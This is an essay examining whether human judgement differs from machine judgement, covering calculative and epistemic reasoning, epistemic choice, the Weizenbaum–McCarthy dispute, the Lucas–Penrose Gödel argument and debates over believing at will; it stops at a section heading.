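# What distinguishes human judgement from machine judgement: calculation, the choice of beliefs, or something else

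## The argument and the terms it uses

Philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have long disputed whether people bring anything to a decision that a computer cannot. By the 1970s, one program recommended antibiotics for hospital patients and another had beaten a champion at checkers. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was arguing that computers ought not to do the work of judges or psychiatrists, however well they might do it. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) replied that a computer's competence at a given task should be judged on evidence, and that for most tasks there was not yet enough evidence to judge it.

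One argument in this dispute starts from the concession that computers probably calculate better than people, and probably work out what is true better too, or soon will. If there is still a good reason to involve people in decisions, the argument goes, it must lie in some other part of deciding. How much this proves depends on what the argument's terms mean and on a premise that is easy to miss.

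### Four terms

Calculative reasoning means reaching a result by steps that a fixed procedure determines once the inputs and goal are set. An example is splitting a restaurant bill four ways with a service charge. If two diners get different totals, at least one has made a mistake, and rechecking the steps will show where.

Epistemic reasoning is working out what is true or probable from evidence. For example, someone who comes home to a silent fridge might try the light switch and then look at the neighbours' windows to find out whether the fault is in the fridge, the house or the street. Epistemic reasoning overlaps with calculation, since people often find things out by calculating, as in weather forecasting.

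Epistemic choice is deciding what to believe, whether to suspend belief, or what to investigate, when the evidence allows more than one answer. Jackson (2026), in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, gives an example. You send a close friend an important message, and two days pass without a reply. Your last conversation was a little tense, and the friend has been liking other people's posts, but the friend also tends to withdraw when work piles up. You could believe that the friend is avoiding you, believe that there is an innocent explanation, or leave the matter open. Jackson holds that each would be rational. You would then have what Jackson calls epistemic options, meaning that at a given time, and on the same evidence, more than one attitude to the same claim is rational for you. Jackson acknowledges that most philosophers deny that there are such cases.

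The phrase "epistemic choice" has no settled use, and the sense just given is a stipulation. Vincent Ostrom's *Epistemic choice* brought it into political economy in connection with public choice, the economic study of political decisions. Fotos, in *Vincent Ostrom's revolutionary science of association*, discusses how scholars analyse policy and describes Ostrom as challenging "epistemic choices". Both uses concern the study of politics and policy, while the example here is of one person wondering about a silent friend.

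Judgement, finally, means settling what to think or do about a particular case, as a teacher does when deciding whether to give a pupil with a particular excuse an extension. This definition is deliberately thin, and some writers want much more. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a human judgement as a commitment about the world that involves a person's values, identity and emotions, and in which the person stands to lose something by being wrong. It treats a language model's "judgement" as only a spread of probabilities over possible next words. This may be a good account of what people do, but using it as a definition would make "machine judgement" a contradiction in terms and settle the dispute by wording alone. Under the thin definition, a machine that settles a case has judged it, and we can still ask what, if anything, its judgement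 lacks.

### Written rules and learned models

The term "machine" also needs care, because a program with written rules and a model that learns from data work differently. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on antibiotics, contained more than 200 rules, each listing preconditions and a conclusion to draw or an action to take when they held. A physician who doubted a recommendation could ask how the program had reached it, and Moor reports that experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases in a preliminary evaluation. Arthur Samuel's checkers program combined a supplied formula with learning. The formula scored a board position by adding up its weighted features, but the program adjusted the weights over many games, some of them against itself, and went from playing badly to beating a champion. A large language model relies far more on learning. It is a neural network,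 a very large web of simple arithmetic units, which developers train on text to predict what comes next and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a model acquires in training lie in the billions of computations it performs for every word, and its developers do not understand how it does most of what it does. After training, each computation is still arithmetic determined by the model's stored numbers, apart from any random draw among likely next words. In that sense a learned model calculates just as MYCIN did, but nobody chose its steps, and nobody can look them up as a physician could look up MYCIN's rules.

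### The argument in premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Deciding involves calculating, working out what is true, and something further.
2. Machines are, or will be, better than people at calculating.
3. Machines are, or will be, better than people at working out what is true.
4. The distinctive value of human involvement in decisions lies only where machines are not better.
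5. So the distinctive value of human involvement lies in the something further.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. It depends on two unstated assumptions, that human involvement has some distinctive value and that machines will not also turn out to be better than people at the "something further". A person who expects machines to overtake people at everything can accept premises 1 to 4 and conclude that no distinctive value is left.

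Premise 1 also contains a blank, which writers have filled in very different ways. The candidates include epistemic choice, the skill of seeing which rule fits the case at hand, the capacity to believe or act for a reason, and the capacity to commit oneself when reasons do not settle the choice, as in what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices in *Human in the Loop!*. These capacities are different, so evidence that machines lack one need not show that they lack another.

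The word "better" is also ambiguous. Moor distinguishes decisions under clear standards, where results can be sorted into correct and incorrect, from decisions under fuzzy standards, where they often cannot. Someone who bets on horses builds up a record, and if the horses keep winning, it hardly matters whether the bettor can explain the picks. A professor's grades or a person's choice of career yield no such record, so anyone assessing them has to look at the justifications. Premises 2 and 3 fit decisions made under clear standards. The something further may well involve fuzzy standards, and there "machines are not better" could mean either that machines do worse or that nobody knows how to judge which does better.

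In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) takes a similar view, distinguishing fact-based decisions from judgement-based ones. He writes that if a machine were demonstrably better than a person at diagnosing cancer from a test result, anyone would choose the machine because they would want the more accurate tool. He treats "What's the right thing to do here?" as a different sort of question, along with what immigration policy is proper and how to weigh one person's right to play music against a neighbour's right to quiet. Schneier expects machines eventually to beat both people and human-machine teams at factual tasks, as they have at chess, but expects fundamental value judgements to stay with people.

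Schneier uses "judgement" more narrowly than the definition above, which also covers a radiologist deciding whether a shadow is a tumour. He accepts something close to premises 2 and 3 and fills the blank in premise 1 with questions of value, but he does not say why those questions should stay with people. Keith Douglas raised this in a comment when the essay appeared on Schneier's blog as *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. He asked whether people are meant to be better at such questions, or whether the questions are only hard enough to call for caution. He also asked what should happen when someone claims that a system is better at some ethical matter. If people should keep these questions because they are better at them, that claim would be a reason to reconsider which ones they keep.

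### A choice between two treatments

Schneier's tumour example stops at the diagnosis. In an imaginary continuation, with numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, a patient and her doctor must choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Surgery cures 90% of such patients but leaves 20% of those it cures with a lasting injury. Radiotherapy cures 87% and leaves 5% of those it cures with the same injury. A cure without injury scores 100, and no cure scores 0.

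What remains is a score for being cured and living with the injury. Say that the patient puts it at 80. The expected value of a treatment is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up:

- Surgery: 0.90 × (0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 80) = 86.4
- Radiotherapy: 0.87 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 80) = 86.1

Surgery scores slightly higher. If she rates life with the injury at 70, surgery falls to 84.6 and radiotherapy to 85.7, so radiotherapy scores higher. The two treatments score the same if she rates it at about 78.

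The multiplying and adding is calculation, which a machine does easily. The 90 and the 87 come from epistemic reasoning about whether the tumour has spread, how earlier patients fared, and which of them resemble this one. Some of that reasoning may leave room for epistemic choice. If two pathologists disagree about how aggressive the tumour is, the doctor might side with one, suspend belief, or order another biopsy and lose two weeks. Jackson lists medical diagnosis and treatment among the areas where people have epistemic options, because the evidence there is of many kinds and hard to combine.

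Choosing between a score of 70 and 80 for the injury seems to be neither calculation nor finding out. No procedure derives the score from the other numbers, and the trial data contain nothing about how much this patient would mind the injury. The sums also don't show that she ought to choose by expected value. She might want the best chance of a cure, whatever comes with it.

One objection is that her rating is a fact about her like any other. A system with a long enough record of her choices might predict it, perhaps more accurately than her doctor could, and then the part that seemed to be neither calculation nor finding out would be finding out after all. The objection is stronger if she has a rating before she starts to deliberate. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that some tasks have no fixed target in advance. A person who at first weighs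 quality and cost equally may come to care more about quality after seeing that the options hardly differ in cost, so working through the options helps create the standard for choosing among them. If the patient's rating takes shape only as she talks through what the injury would mean for her work and her family, there was no rating to discover beforehand. A machine might still forecast the rating she would arrive at, but the forecast would not settle the matter for her.

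Someone can know what they prefer and still not know what they ought to do. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, imagines a self-driving car that can predict almost perfectly what harm it would do by hitting one person or five. The person who must set the car's rule may know all of that and still not know whether the car ought to turn. Cox calls this normative uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what one ought to do. The patient, too, may know exactly which treatment she would prefer and still wonder whether she owes it to her children to take the better chance of a cure.

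### Ability, and the reason to want a person

Premise 4 conflates the question of what people can do that machines cannot with the question of why it might matter that a person decides, even if machines can do everything people can. Someone may want an old friend to give the speech at a wedding while knowing that a hired writer would produce a better one. Under premise 4, human involvement matters only where machines fall short, so such a reason cannot count.

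*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) states that human involvement is valuable because people have capabilities that machines lack, and gives moral responsibility as the first example. Responsibility is an awkward example because it can matter in two ways. People may decide more carefully because they will have to answer for the result, in which case responsibility matters because it improves their ability to decide. But a patient may also want someone who can answer to her afterwards, even if this doesn't improve the decision. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) defends a claim of the second kind. It argues that when a person's life or liberty is at stake, letting a machine decide can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it decided rightly, because respect for the person's dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision.

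Moor had already separated the two questions by distinguishing the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a United States president's decisions, but only one at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Moor concludes that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are. His conclusion is similar to that of the argument above, but he reaches it without premise 4. His reason is that people want computers to work for human ends, and this would hold even if computers reasoned very well about ends.

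Legal scholars have their own version of premise 4. They debate whether people should have a right to a human decision, meaning a right to have a person make certain decisions about them. Those who favour machines reply that appeals to dignity or fairness establish at most a right to a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument and objects that it assumes people know what "better" is. The objection is strong where the standard itself is in doubt, as it may be for the patient, but it does not show that a human decision has any value of its own. Defenders of human decisions still need an argument for that.

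Fourati and colleagues sort the grounds for keeping people involved along similar lines. The first is that people may contribute something machines lack, and it weakens as machines improve. The other two do not depend on what machines lack: people may need or value taking part, and the target may take shape only through their taking part. One of their examples of needing to take part is a physician who must review and authorise an AI system's treatment recommendation because the physician remains responsible for the decision. This example gives weaker support than it seems to. The physician is responsible partly because laws and hospitals assign responsibility that way, and they could assign it elsewhere. To show that the patient would lose something by such a change, one would have to show that she is owed a decision by a person, and the physician's current legal position does not establish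 that.

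## Calculation, and the tradition that opposes it to judgement

Premise 1 treats calculating as one part of deciding. Thomas Hobbes thought it was all there was to reasoning. In *Leviathan* (1651) he wrote that reason is "nothing but reckoning", meaning adding and subtracting, which he believed people do with words as well as numbers. In his example from *De Corpore* (1655), someone sees a shape in the distance, then sees it move, then hears it talk, and adds "body", "living" and "rational" to get "man". He thought lawyers likewise add laws and facts to find out whether somebody did right or wrong.

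Hobbes expected people to dispute the results of calculation, because even able people make mistakes. When two of them disagree about a result, he noted, neither can simply declare that right reason is on his side. They must agree on an arbitrator and accept the ruling, or they will fight or never settle the matter.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped that calculation could settle disagreements without an arbitrator. He planned a notation that would give every simple concept a number and every complex concept the product of its parts' numbers. In a paper of 1679 he tried 2 for "animal" and 3 for "rational", which makes "man" 6. "Man is an animal" is then true because 6 is divisible by 2. Once the notation covered everything, two philosophers who disagreed could take up their pens and say "let us calculate". But the division works only after someone has decided that a human being is a rational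 animal and nothing more. A critic who thinks this definition leaves something out will want a different number for "man", and division can't show which number is right.

The hope persisted after Leibniz. *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, by the historian of science Lorraine Daston (2007), opens with a figure that the Marquis de Condorcet calculated in 1785 to express how much risk of a false conviction a just society could accept. The figure was 0.999993, which leaves a risk of about seven in a million. Yet mathematicians of probability at the time did not think their results could overrule good sense. Daston told Phenomenal World (2020) that when the theory gave an answer that a reasonable person would not have given, these mathematicians concluded that the theory needed revising.

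### How calculation lost its standing

In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, Daston (2017) asks how calculation, which schools had taught alongside reading and writing since Babylon, almost ceased to count as an intellectual activity, and much of her answer concerns who did the calculating.

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to compute some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith on the pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas into additions and subtractions, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic carried these out. Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most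 limited intelligence. Charles Babbage returned to this remark many times. He reasoned that if people could do the sums without thinking, a machine could do them too, and he set about designing one.

Babbage's engines never did the work he intended for them. A French businessman invented the first calculating machine sturdy enough to sell, the Arithmometer, in 1820, but few offices used it before the 1870s. A 1933 survey found that people still did most scientific calculation with pen, paper and printed tables. Prony's workers had used no tool more complicated than a quill. So calculation came to seem mechanical well before machines did much of it, when employers found that they could divide it among low-paid workers for whom they had little respect.

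According to Daston, the first calculating machines led people to conclude that at least some calculation was mindless, rather than that machines were intelligent. In a review of *Reckoning with Matter*, Matthew Jones's history of these machines, Daston (2018) also writes that once machines could calculate, calculation "ceased thereby to count as intelligence". By the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet was testing two calculating prodigies in his laboratory and wondering how remarkable they were; one of them lost to a department-store cashier at multiplying small numbers.

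"Mindless" was a poor description of the work. The human computers at the Greenwich observatory, many of them teenagers, protested in 1837 that their normal hours already meant an "oppressive and tedious application of the mind". Machines changed who had to do the thinking, but they did not remove the need for it. At the British *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for sailors, the superintendent could once tell a single employee to "do the Moon Transit" and collect the finished pages four or five months later. After he brought in calculating machines around 1930, the same job took six or seven people and 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and he estimated that preparation now made up 20 to 30% of the work. Daston calls the skill of breaking a large calculation into such steps analytical intelligence. Prony's algebraicists had it, and she thinks they deserve more attention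 than the workers who inspired Babbage.

This history explains why "merely calculating" sounds like an insult, but it does not refute Hobbes. He could have replied that Prony had shown how reasoning can be broken down into additions, and that the steps look unintelligent only because they are small. As Daston says at the end of her lecture, making calculation more algorithmic is a long way from making intelligence algorithmic. For that, people first had to believe that intelligence could be reduced to calculation, and want to reduce it.

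### Turing's human computer

In 1936, when "computer" still usually meant a person who did calculations, Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* set out exactly what such a person does. The computer works on squared paper, which Turing simplifies to one long strip of squares. He uses a limited stock of symbols, because with too many, some would look alike. He takes in only a few squares at a glance. Turing's example is that we can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. What the computer does next depends only on the symbols in view and on his "state of mind", of which there are finitely many. In a single step he can change a symbol, look at a nearby square and pass into another state of mind. If he stops for the day, he can leave a note recording exactly where he has got to, and anyone can carry on from it.

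A fixed procedure, in this exact sense, is a finite table. For each state and each symbol in view, the table lists what to write, where to look next and which state to enter. Adding one to a number in binary notation needs only one working state. Whoever follows the table starts at the right-hand end. If the digit is 1, they replace it with 0, move one square left and stay in the same state. If it is 0, or the square is blank, they write 1 and stop. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), and they need not know that the marks stand for numbers.

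Turing then described a machine that could follow any such table written on its strip, which is the idea behind the general-purpose computer. The claim that such tables cover everything people would recognise as a fixed procedure is now called the Church–Turing thesis. Nobody can prove it, because "what people would recognise" has no mathematical definition, but several different attempts to define a procedure turned out to cover the same calculations. Turing also proved that no table can be used to determine, for every formula of elementary logic, whether the formula is provable, so two philosophers who sit down to calculate are not always guaranteed an answer, even in pure logic.

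Calculative reasoning has another limit, unrelated to Turing's theorem. Once someone has chosen a table and supplied the inputs, the table fixes each step. But someone must first recognise that the particular case calls for that table, and Kant assigned this task to judgement. The inputs can matter just as much as the choice of table, as they did in the patient's choice between surgery and radiotherapy. In a simpler version of that choice, again with invented numbers, surgery succeeds 90% of the time, and the patient scores life after it at 80. Radiotherapy succeeds only 80% of the time but is gentler, and she scores life after it at 90. If either treatment fails, she scores the result at 20.

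- Surgery: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74
- Radiotherapy: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76

Radiotherapy has the higher total. If we lower the 90 to 85, its total falls to 72, and surgery's is higher. If the patient's two sons disagree about whether 85 or 90 is right, they can sit down and calculate, as Leibniz proposed, agree on every line of both sums, and still disagree.

Radiotherapy's lead also depends on the patient's score of 20 for failure. A successful outcome contributes 72 points to each total, since 0.9 × 80 and 0.8 × 90 are equal, so the two treatments would tie if she scored failure at 0. But the arithmetic doesn't require the scores to come from a person. If a program supplied the same scores, the totals would be the same.

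### People who calculate instead of judging

Martin Heidegger used "calculation" much more broadly. In a 1955 speech, published in English in *Discourse on Thinking*, he contrasted calculative thinking with meditative thinking. Someone who thinks calculatively takes conditions and purposes as given, looks for the most promising or economical way to serve those purposes, then hurries on to the next prospect. A meditative thinker stops to consider what it all means. Heidegger added that calculative thinking needs neither numbers nor a computer. A mayor planning a bypass would be thinking calculatively in his sense, even though no table like Turing's determines where the road should go.

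Heidegger's distinction between calculative and meditative thinking is therefore not a distinction between what machines do and what people do, even though machines calculate. He thought people needed both kinds of thinking, and he complained that the people of his own time were in flight from the meditative kind. On his account, giving a decision to a person does not ensure that anyone will meditate on it.

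Hannah Arendt, who had studied under Heidegger, made a related complaint about the people who made American policy in Vietnam. Her essay *Lying in Politics* is about the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of that policy, which reached the press in 1971. She wrote that these policymakers prided themselves on being rational, but they "did not judge; they calculated", and they had an irrational confidence that reality was calculable. Joseph Weizenbaum later quoted the passage in a book, and Berry (2023) reproduces it in *The Limits of Computation*.

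One document from the period shows what she might have had in mind. In February 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recommended a bombing campaign against North Vietnam even though he put its odds of success somewhere between 25% and 75%. A range that wide can hardly support a calculation, though a defender could say that Bundy was being candid about how little he knew.

The officials whom Arendt accused of calculating were people who chose the war themselves, whatever help they had from machines. She distinguished two ways in which people can decide. Anyone who wants to use her distinction to separate people from machines must also show that machines can decide in only one of those ways.

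John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, thought that complaints of this kind blamed the wrong thing. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he wrote that when the Defense Department or anyone else puts wrong assumptions into a computer program and gets wrong answers, the fault is in the assumptions, and there is no reason to criticise rationality or logic. This is a good answer to anyone who holds that calculation itself leads to disaster. Arendt could still say that "this can be calculated" was the planners' worst assumption, and that they could not have found the mistake by checking their sums. McCarthy could have agreed. Somebody has to examine the assumptions, and neither position settles whether it must be a human.

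### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. People responded to it as though it cared about them, which disturbed him enough to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). A short summary of the same title by the American Social Science Research Council (SSRC) highlights his distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and compare apples with oranges without first turning each into a number.

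People rarely attach numbers to the things they compare, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a set of scores for which that person always picks the option with the highest expected score. Someone who has never thought in numbers may therefore choose exactly as a calculator with the right scores would. Weizenbaum could answer that the scores only record choices the person reached in another way. That is fair, but then "choosing" describes how someone arrives at an option, and a machine might still arrive at the same options by "deciding".

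Weizenbaum's views about what computers cannot do are easy to confuse with his views about what people should not have them do. Weizenbaum thought McCarthy's draft review of the book had confused them, and in April 1976 the two men exchanged angry replies by computer mail. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) lists the "main points" McCarthy had attributed to him, beginning with the claim that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. He denied having said this. He had written that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers could never do something.

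He did maintain that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer cannot learn about the world by growing up as people do. McCarthy replied that people who are deaf and blind still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. His example shows that a person can manage with far less sensory experience than usual. It provides little evidence about managing without a body or a childhood, since deaf and blind people have both, and other people brought them up.

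Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, put Weizenbaum's point better than Weizenbaum had. He dismissed much of the book as repeated assertions of personal faith, including what he took to be a prophecy that machines would never match human creative imagination. But Lederberg (1976) found one argument more persuasive. He wrote that the knowledge behind compassion and judgement needs the lifelong experience of having been human, and in particular of having shared love. He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would be given that experience. This claim is more modest than the claim that machines cannot judge. Machines lack one source of knowledge, but it remains open how much of the same knowledge they might pick up in other ways, for instance from the enormous amount that people have written about love.

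Weizenbaum accepted the second point on the list, that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. He kept this separate from the question of what computers are able to do. In a passage from the book that Berry quotes, he wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of the decisions may even be correct. But he argued that they ought not to be given such tasks, because they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

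Weizenbaum had more than one reason for this. The one in that passage concerns the grounds of the decision, and it depends on the earlier claim that computers are alien. The objection would no longer apply if a computer came to decide on the grounds a good judge would use. In his reply to McCarthy, he also feared that machine therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he compared a "cure" of this kind to a lobotomy, which also removes symptoms. That fear applies however well the machine reasons, but it depends on a prediction about patients that nobody had tested. McCarthy thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, but he wanted to debate whether it could be immoral to attempt one if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects as they would a medicine. Such a trial could test for the change in self-image that Weizenbaum predicted.

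Weizenbaum also worried about whether anyone could contest a computer's decision. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) contrasts two kinds of program. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories, so a user who disputed a result after ruling out a programming error was disputing a specific piece of mathematics. Many government and military programs were patchworks of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked, so someone who disagreed with a result had no theory to dispute. This problem is worse with a learned model, since nobody even strung its steps together by hand. But not every program has the problem, as Mathlab shows, and people can have it too. An experienced official who cannot say how he reached a decision leaves the person affected with just as little to argue against.

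Much of the quarrel had little to do with computers. McCarthy saw the politics of the new left in the book and suspected a connection with academic rivalries at MIT, a suggestion Weizenbaum called "bizarre and absurd". McCarthy also complained, with some justification, that Weizenbaum coupled many of his assertions with counter-assertions. In the SSRC summary, for example, Weizenbaum forbids computers to make important decisions because they will always lack compassion and wisdom, so the whole prohibition rests on what they cannot do. Readers who have followed his objection to machine therapy will keep the prohibition even if machines come to seem wise enough, but those who take the summary to be his argument will drop it.

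### The claim that a computer only calculates

A popular argument is that computers cannot judge because they only calculate, and calculating is not judging. The first premise appears in an essay in The American Scholar, which describes the computer as doing only what people know how to order it to do, through elementary operations on bits, the 1s and 0s of computer code. According to the essay, instructions that look like English only seem to show understanding, because the machine must first translate them into those operations, and someone who can read Dante only in translation does not understand Italian.

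The comparison with Dante is a fair warning against crediting a machine with understanding just because its programming language contains English words. But the wider argument is flawed because it infers what task a system performs from how the system is built. In 1952 Turing played chess against a colleague, Alick Glennie, by following a program he had written on paper, because no computer available to him could run it. He worked out each move by arithmetic, scoring positions and comparing the scores, and the program lost. Prony's workers could have done every one of these calculations, but together the calculations still amounted to playing chess.

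If a system could do only what its smallest parts do, people could not judge either, because a single nerve cell only fires or fails to fire according to the signals it receives. A defender of the argument may answer that a person has something besides nerve cells passing signals, such as consciousness or a stake in the outcome. That may be true, but the argument then depends on that further thing and no longer on the claim that a machine only calculates.

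The phrase "what we know how to order it to do" is also misleading once programs search or learn. A mathematical example from 1996 shows this without involving neural networks. William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory, used a program called EQP to find out whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins had conjectured in the 1930s that they were, and mathematicians including Alfred Tarski had failed to settle it. EQP only substituted symbols for symbols according to written rules, and after about eight days it produced a proof, which mathematicians then checked. McCune could order each substitution without knowing how to order the proof.

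Mathematics suits machines partly because people can check a proof without caring who or what produced it. A program can do some of the checking if somebody writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow by a stated rule. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises as written, but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person who mistranslates the problem can end up with a valid proof of something else. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs a reader who can follow it, and until one has, a confident announcement does not establish that the theorem has been proved.

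None of this shows that computers judge well, or that they do more than settle cases when they judge. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who calls what present machines do "reckoning", thinks that judgement requires a good deal more. But he has to explain what else it requires and why machines lack it, which he cannot do by describing their circuits.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas made a more serious attempt to prove that calculation falls short of thought. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books. It is meant to show that people can establish mathematical truths that no machine can. If it worked, it would overturn the concession about working out what is true.

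The argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, such that a fixed procedure can check any derivation. It is consistent if no one can derive a contradiction in it. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that contains elementary arithmetic, a sentence of arithmetic that is true but that the system cannot prove. Lucas's argument then goes roughly like this:

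1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish. What it proves will be the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence, G, that F cannot prove.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

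Because nothing depends on which machine one starts with, Lucas concluded that no machine could match the mathematician.

The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made as early as 1960, is aimed at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. But F can normally prove that conditional too, so this gives the mathematician no advantage. To assert G outright, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. F cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem, so Lucas's argument requires the mathematician to know that F is consistent even though F cannot prove it.

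Mathematicians may well be confident that a small, familiar system is consistent. But F is supposed to capture everything the mathematician could ever establish. It might be extremely long, and someone shown it might not recognise it as a description of their own mind, let alone see that it is consistent. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms he took to be laws of logic. In 1902, when the second volume of this work was already at the printer, a letter from Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

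Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but they give up a claim when they notice, whereas an inconsistent formal system will go on to prove anything. He concluded that people are fallible, not inconsistent in the way a machine would be. But a programmer can write a program that withdraws a claim when it runs into a contradiction. And correcting contradictions as they turn up, in a person or a program, doesn't ensure that none remain. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that Lucas could establish only a much weaker claim: if I am a machine of this kind, I cannot know which one I am and also know that it is consistent.

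Penrose drew a larger conclusion from the argument than Lucas had. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, McCarthy (1995) summarises the thesis of Penrose's two books as the claim that nobody can understand natural minds, or construct artificial ones, without new physics. McCarthy does not object to new physics. Physicists may need it for other reasons, but Gödel's theorem does not show that minds need it if the mathematician cannot be sure that F is consistent.

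## Whether people choose what they believe

A mathematician who cannot prove that a formal system is consistent may still believe that it is, or may leave the question open. If people can choose between such attitudes and machines cannot, epistemic choice could fill the blank in premise 1. But "choosing what to believe" can mean several things. Almost everyone agrees that people decide which questions to look into. Philosophers disagree about whether a person with a given body of evidence ever has more than one rational attitude to choose from, and most deny that anyone can believe something simply by deciding to.

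### Believing at will

In *Deciding to Believe* (1970), Bernard Williams argued that no believer, whatever their psychology, could believe something at will. He contrasted this with blushing at will, which we can't do but can imagine other people doing. Beliefs, he thought, aim at truth. Suppose I could make myself believe that it is raining in Oslo, whether or not it is. I would then have to regard the belief as true while knowing that I had acquired it without regard to its truth. Williams thought that nobody could do this in full consciousness. I could therefore never know that I had acquired a belief I still held at will, and he doubted that anyone could have this ability without being able to know about it.

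In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) accepts a counterexample from Jonathan Bennett. Bennett's imaginary Credamites occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they already have some evidence, and then forget having done so. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes does this, but never remembers doing it for a belief he still holds. If someone tells him where such a belief came from, he either rejects the story or loses the belief.

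Hieronymi still thinks Williams's conclusion is right. Suppose I will die unless I testify convincingly that the butler is innocent, and I am a terrible liar. I have an excellent reason to want to believe he is innocent, but it shows only that the belief would be useful. If it convinces me, I believe that it would be good to think him innocent, but I am as suspicious of him as before.

William Alston argued in 1988, on psychological grounds, that people cannot believe at will. He asked his readers to try believing that the United States is still a British colony, and pointed out that they would fail even for a large reward. A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), calls the view that we can believe anything at any time "insane doxastic voluntarism". Examples like Alston's refute that view, but not the more modest claim that people can choose what to believe when the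 evidence leaves a question unsettled.

Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, defends something close to the modest claim. In his example, two friends have sat through all of Jones's murder trial. One thinks she did it, the other isn't sure, and they agree that both attitudes are rational on the evidence. The unsure friend feels no compulsion either way. He decides to believe that Jones is guilty and does so by thinking "Okay, Jones did it", sincerely trying to get the answer right. Roeber argues that the friend has judged at will, and that if a judgement is itself a belief, he has also believed at will.

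The second step is open to dispute. Nishi Shah and David Velleman hold that a judgement is a mental act that may or may not result in a belief. It is also unclear how much changes when the friend makes his decision. If asked how likely Jones is to be guilty, he should presumably give the same answer as before, since he has learned nothing new. But he is now prepared to assert her guilt and reason from it.

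Salmieri and Bayer (2009), in *How We Choose our Beliefs*, agree with Williams and Alston that we usually can't consider a claim and then simply decide to believe it. They think we choose beliefs by choosing how to answer a question. A student about to divide 276 by 12 doesn't yet know the answer, but she knows that long division will give her exactly one. They argue that she chooses the belief that 276 ÷ 12 = 23 when she chooses the method, though beforehand she can only describe that belief as whatever the division yields.

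Alston had already rejected a suggestion like this. He compared the inquirer to a servant who each morning starts a computer program that opens or closes the doors of a house according to his employer's instructions. The servant doesn't know what the instructions are, so Alston thought the servant could not be responsible for the front door being open. Salmieri and Bayer reply that if the servant forgets to start the program, and the dog escapes through a door that the program would have closed, the servant is to blame, because he was responsible for getting the doors into whatever position his employer wanted. A student is likewise responsible for having a belief that rests on a sound method, even though she could not have named the belief in advance.

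This is a good account of why we can criticise people for their beliefs. It less clearly shows that people choose their beliefs, since one could say that the student chose only to do the division and the belief followed. Either way, it does little to distinguish people from machines. Once the student has chosen long division, a fixed procedure determines the rest. A language model with access to a calculator and a search engine also selects between working something out and looking it up. Anyone who claims that the student chooses her method in a sense in which the model does not has to explain that sense.

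### When the evidence allows more than one attitude

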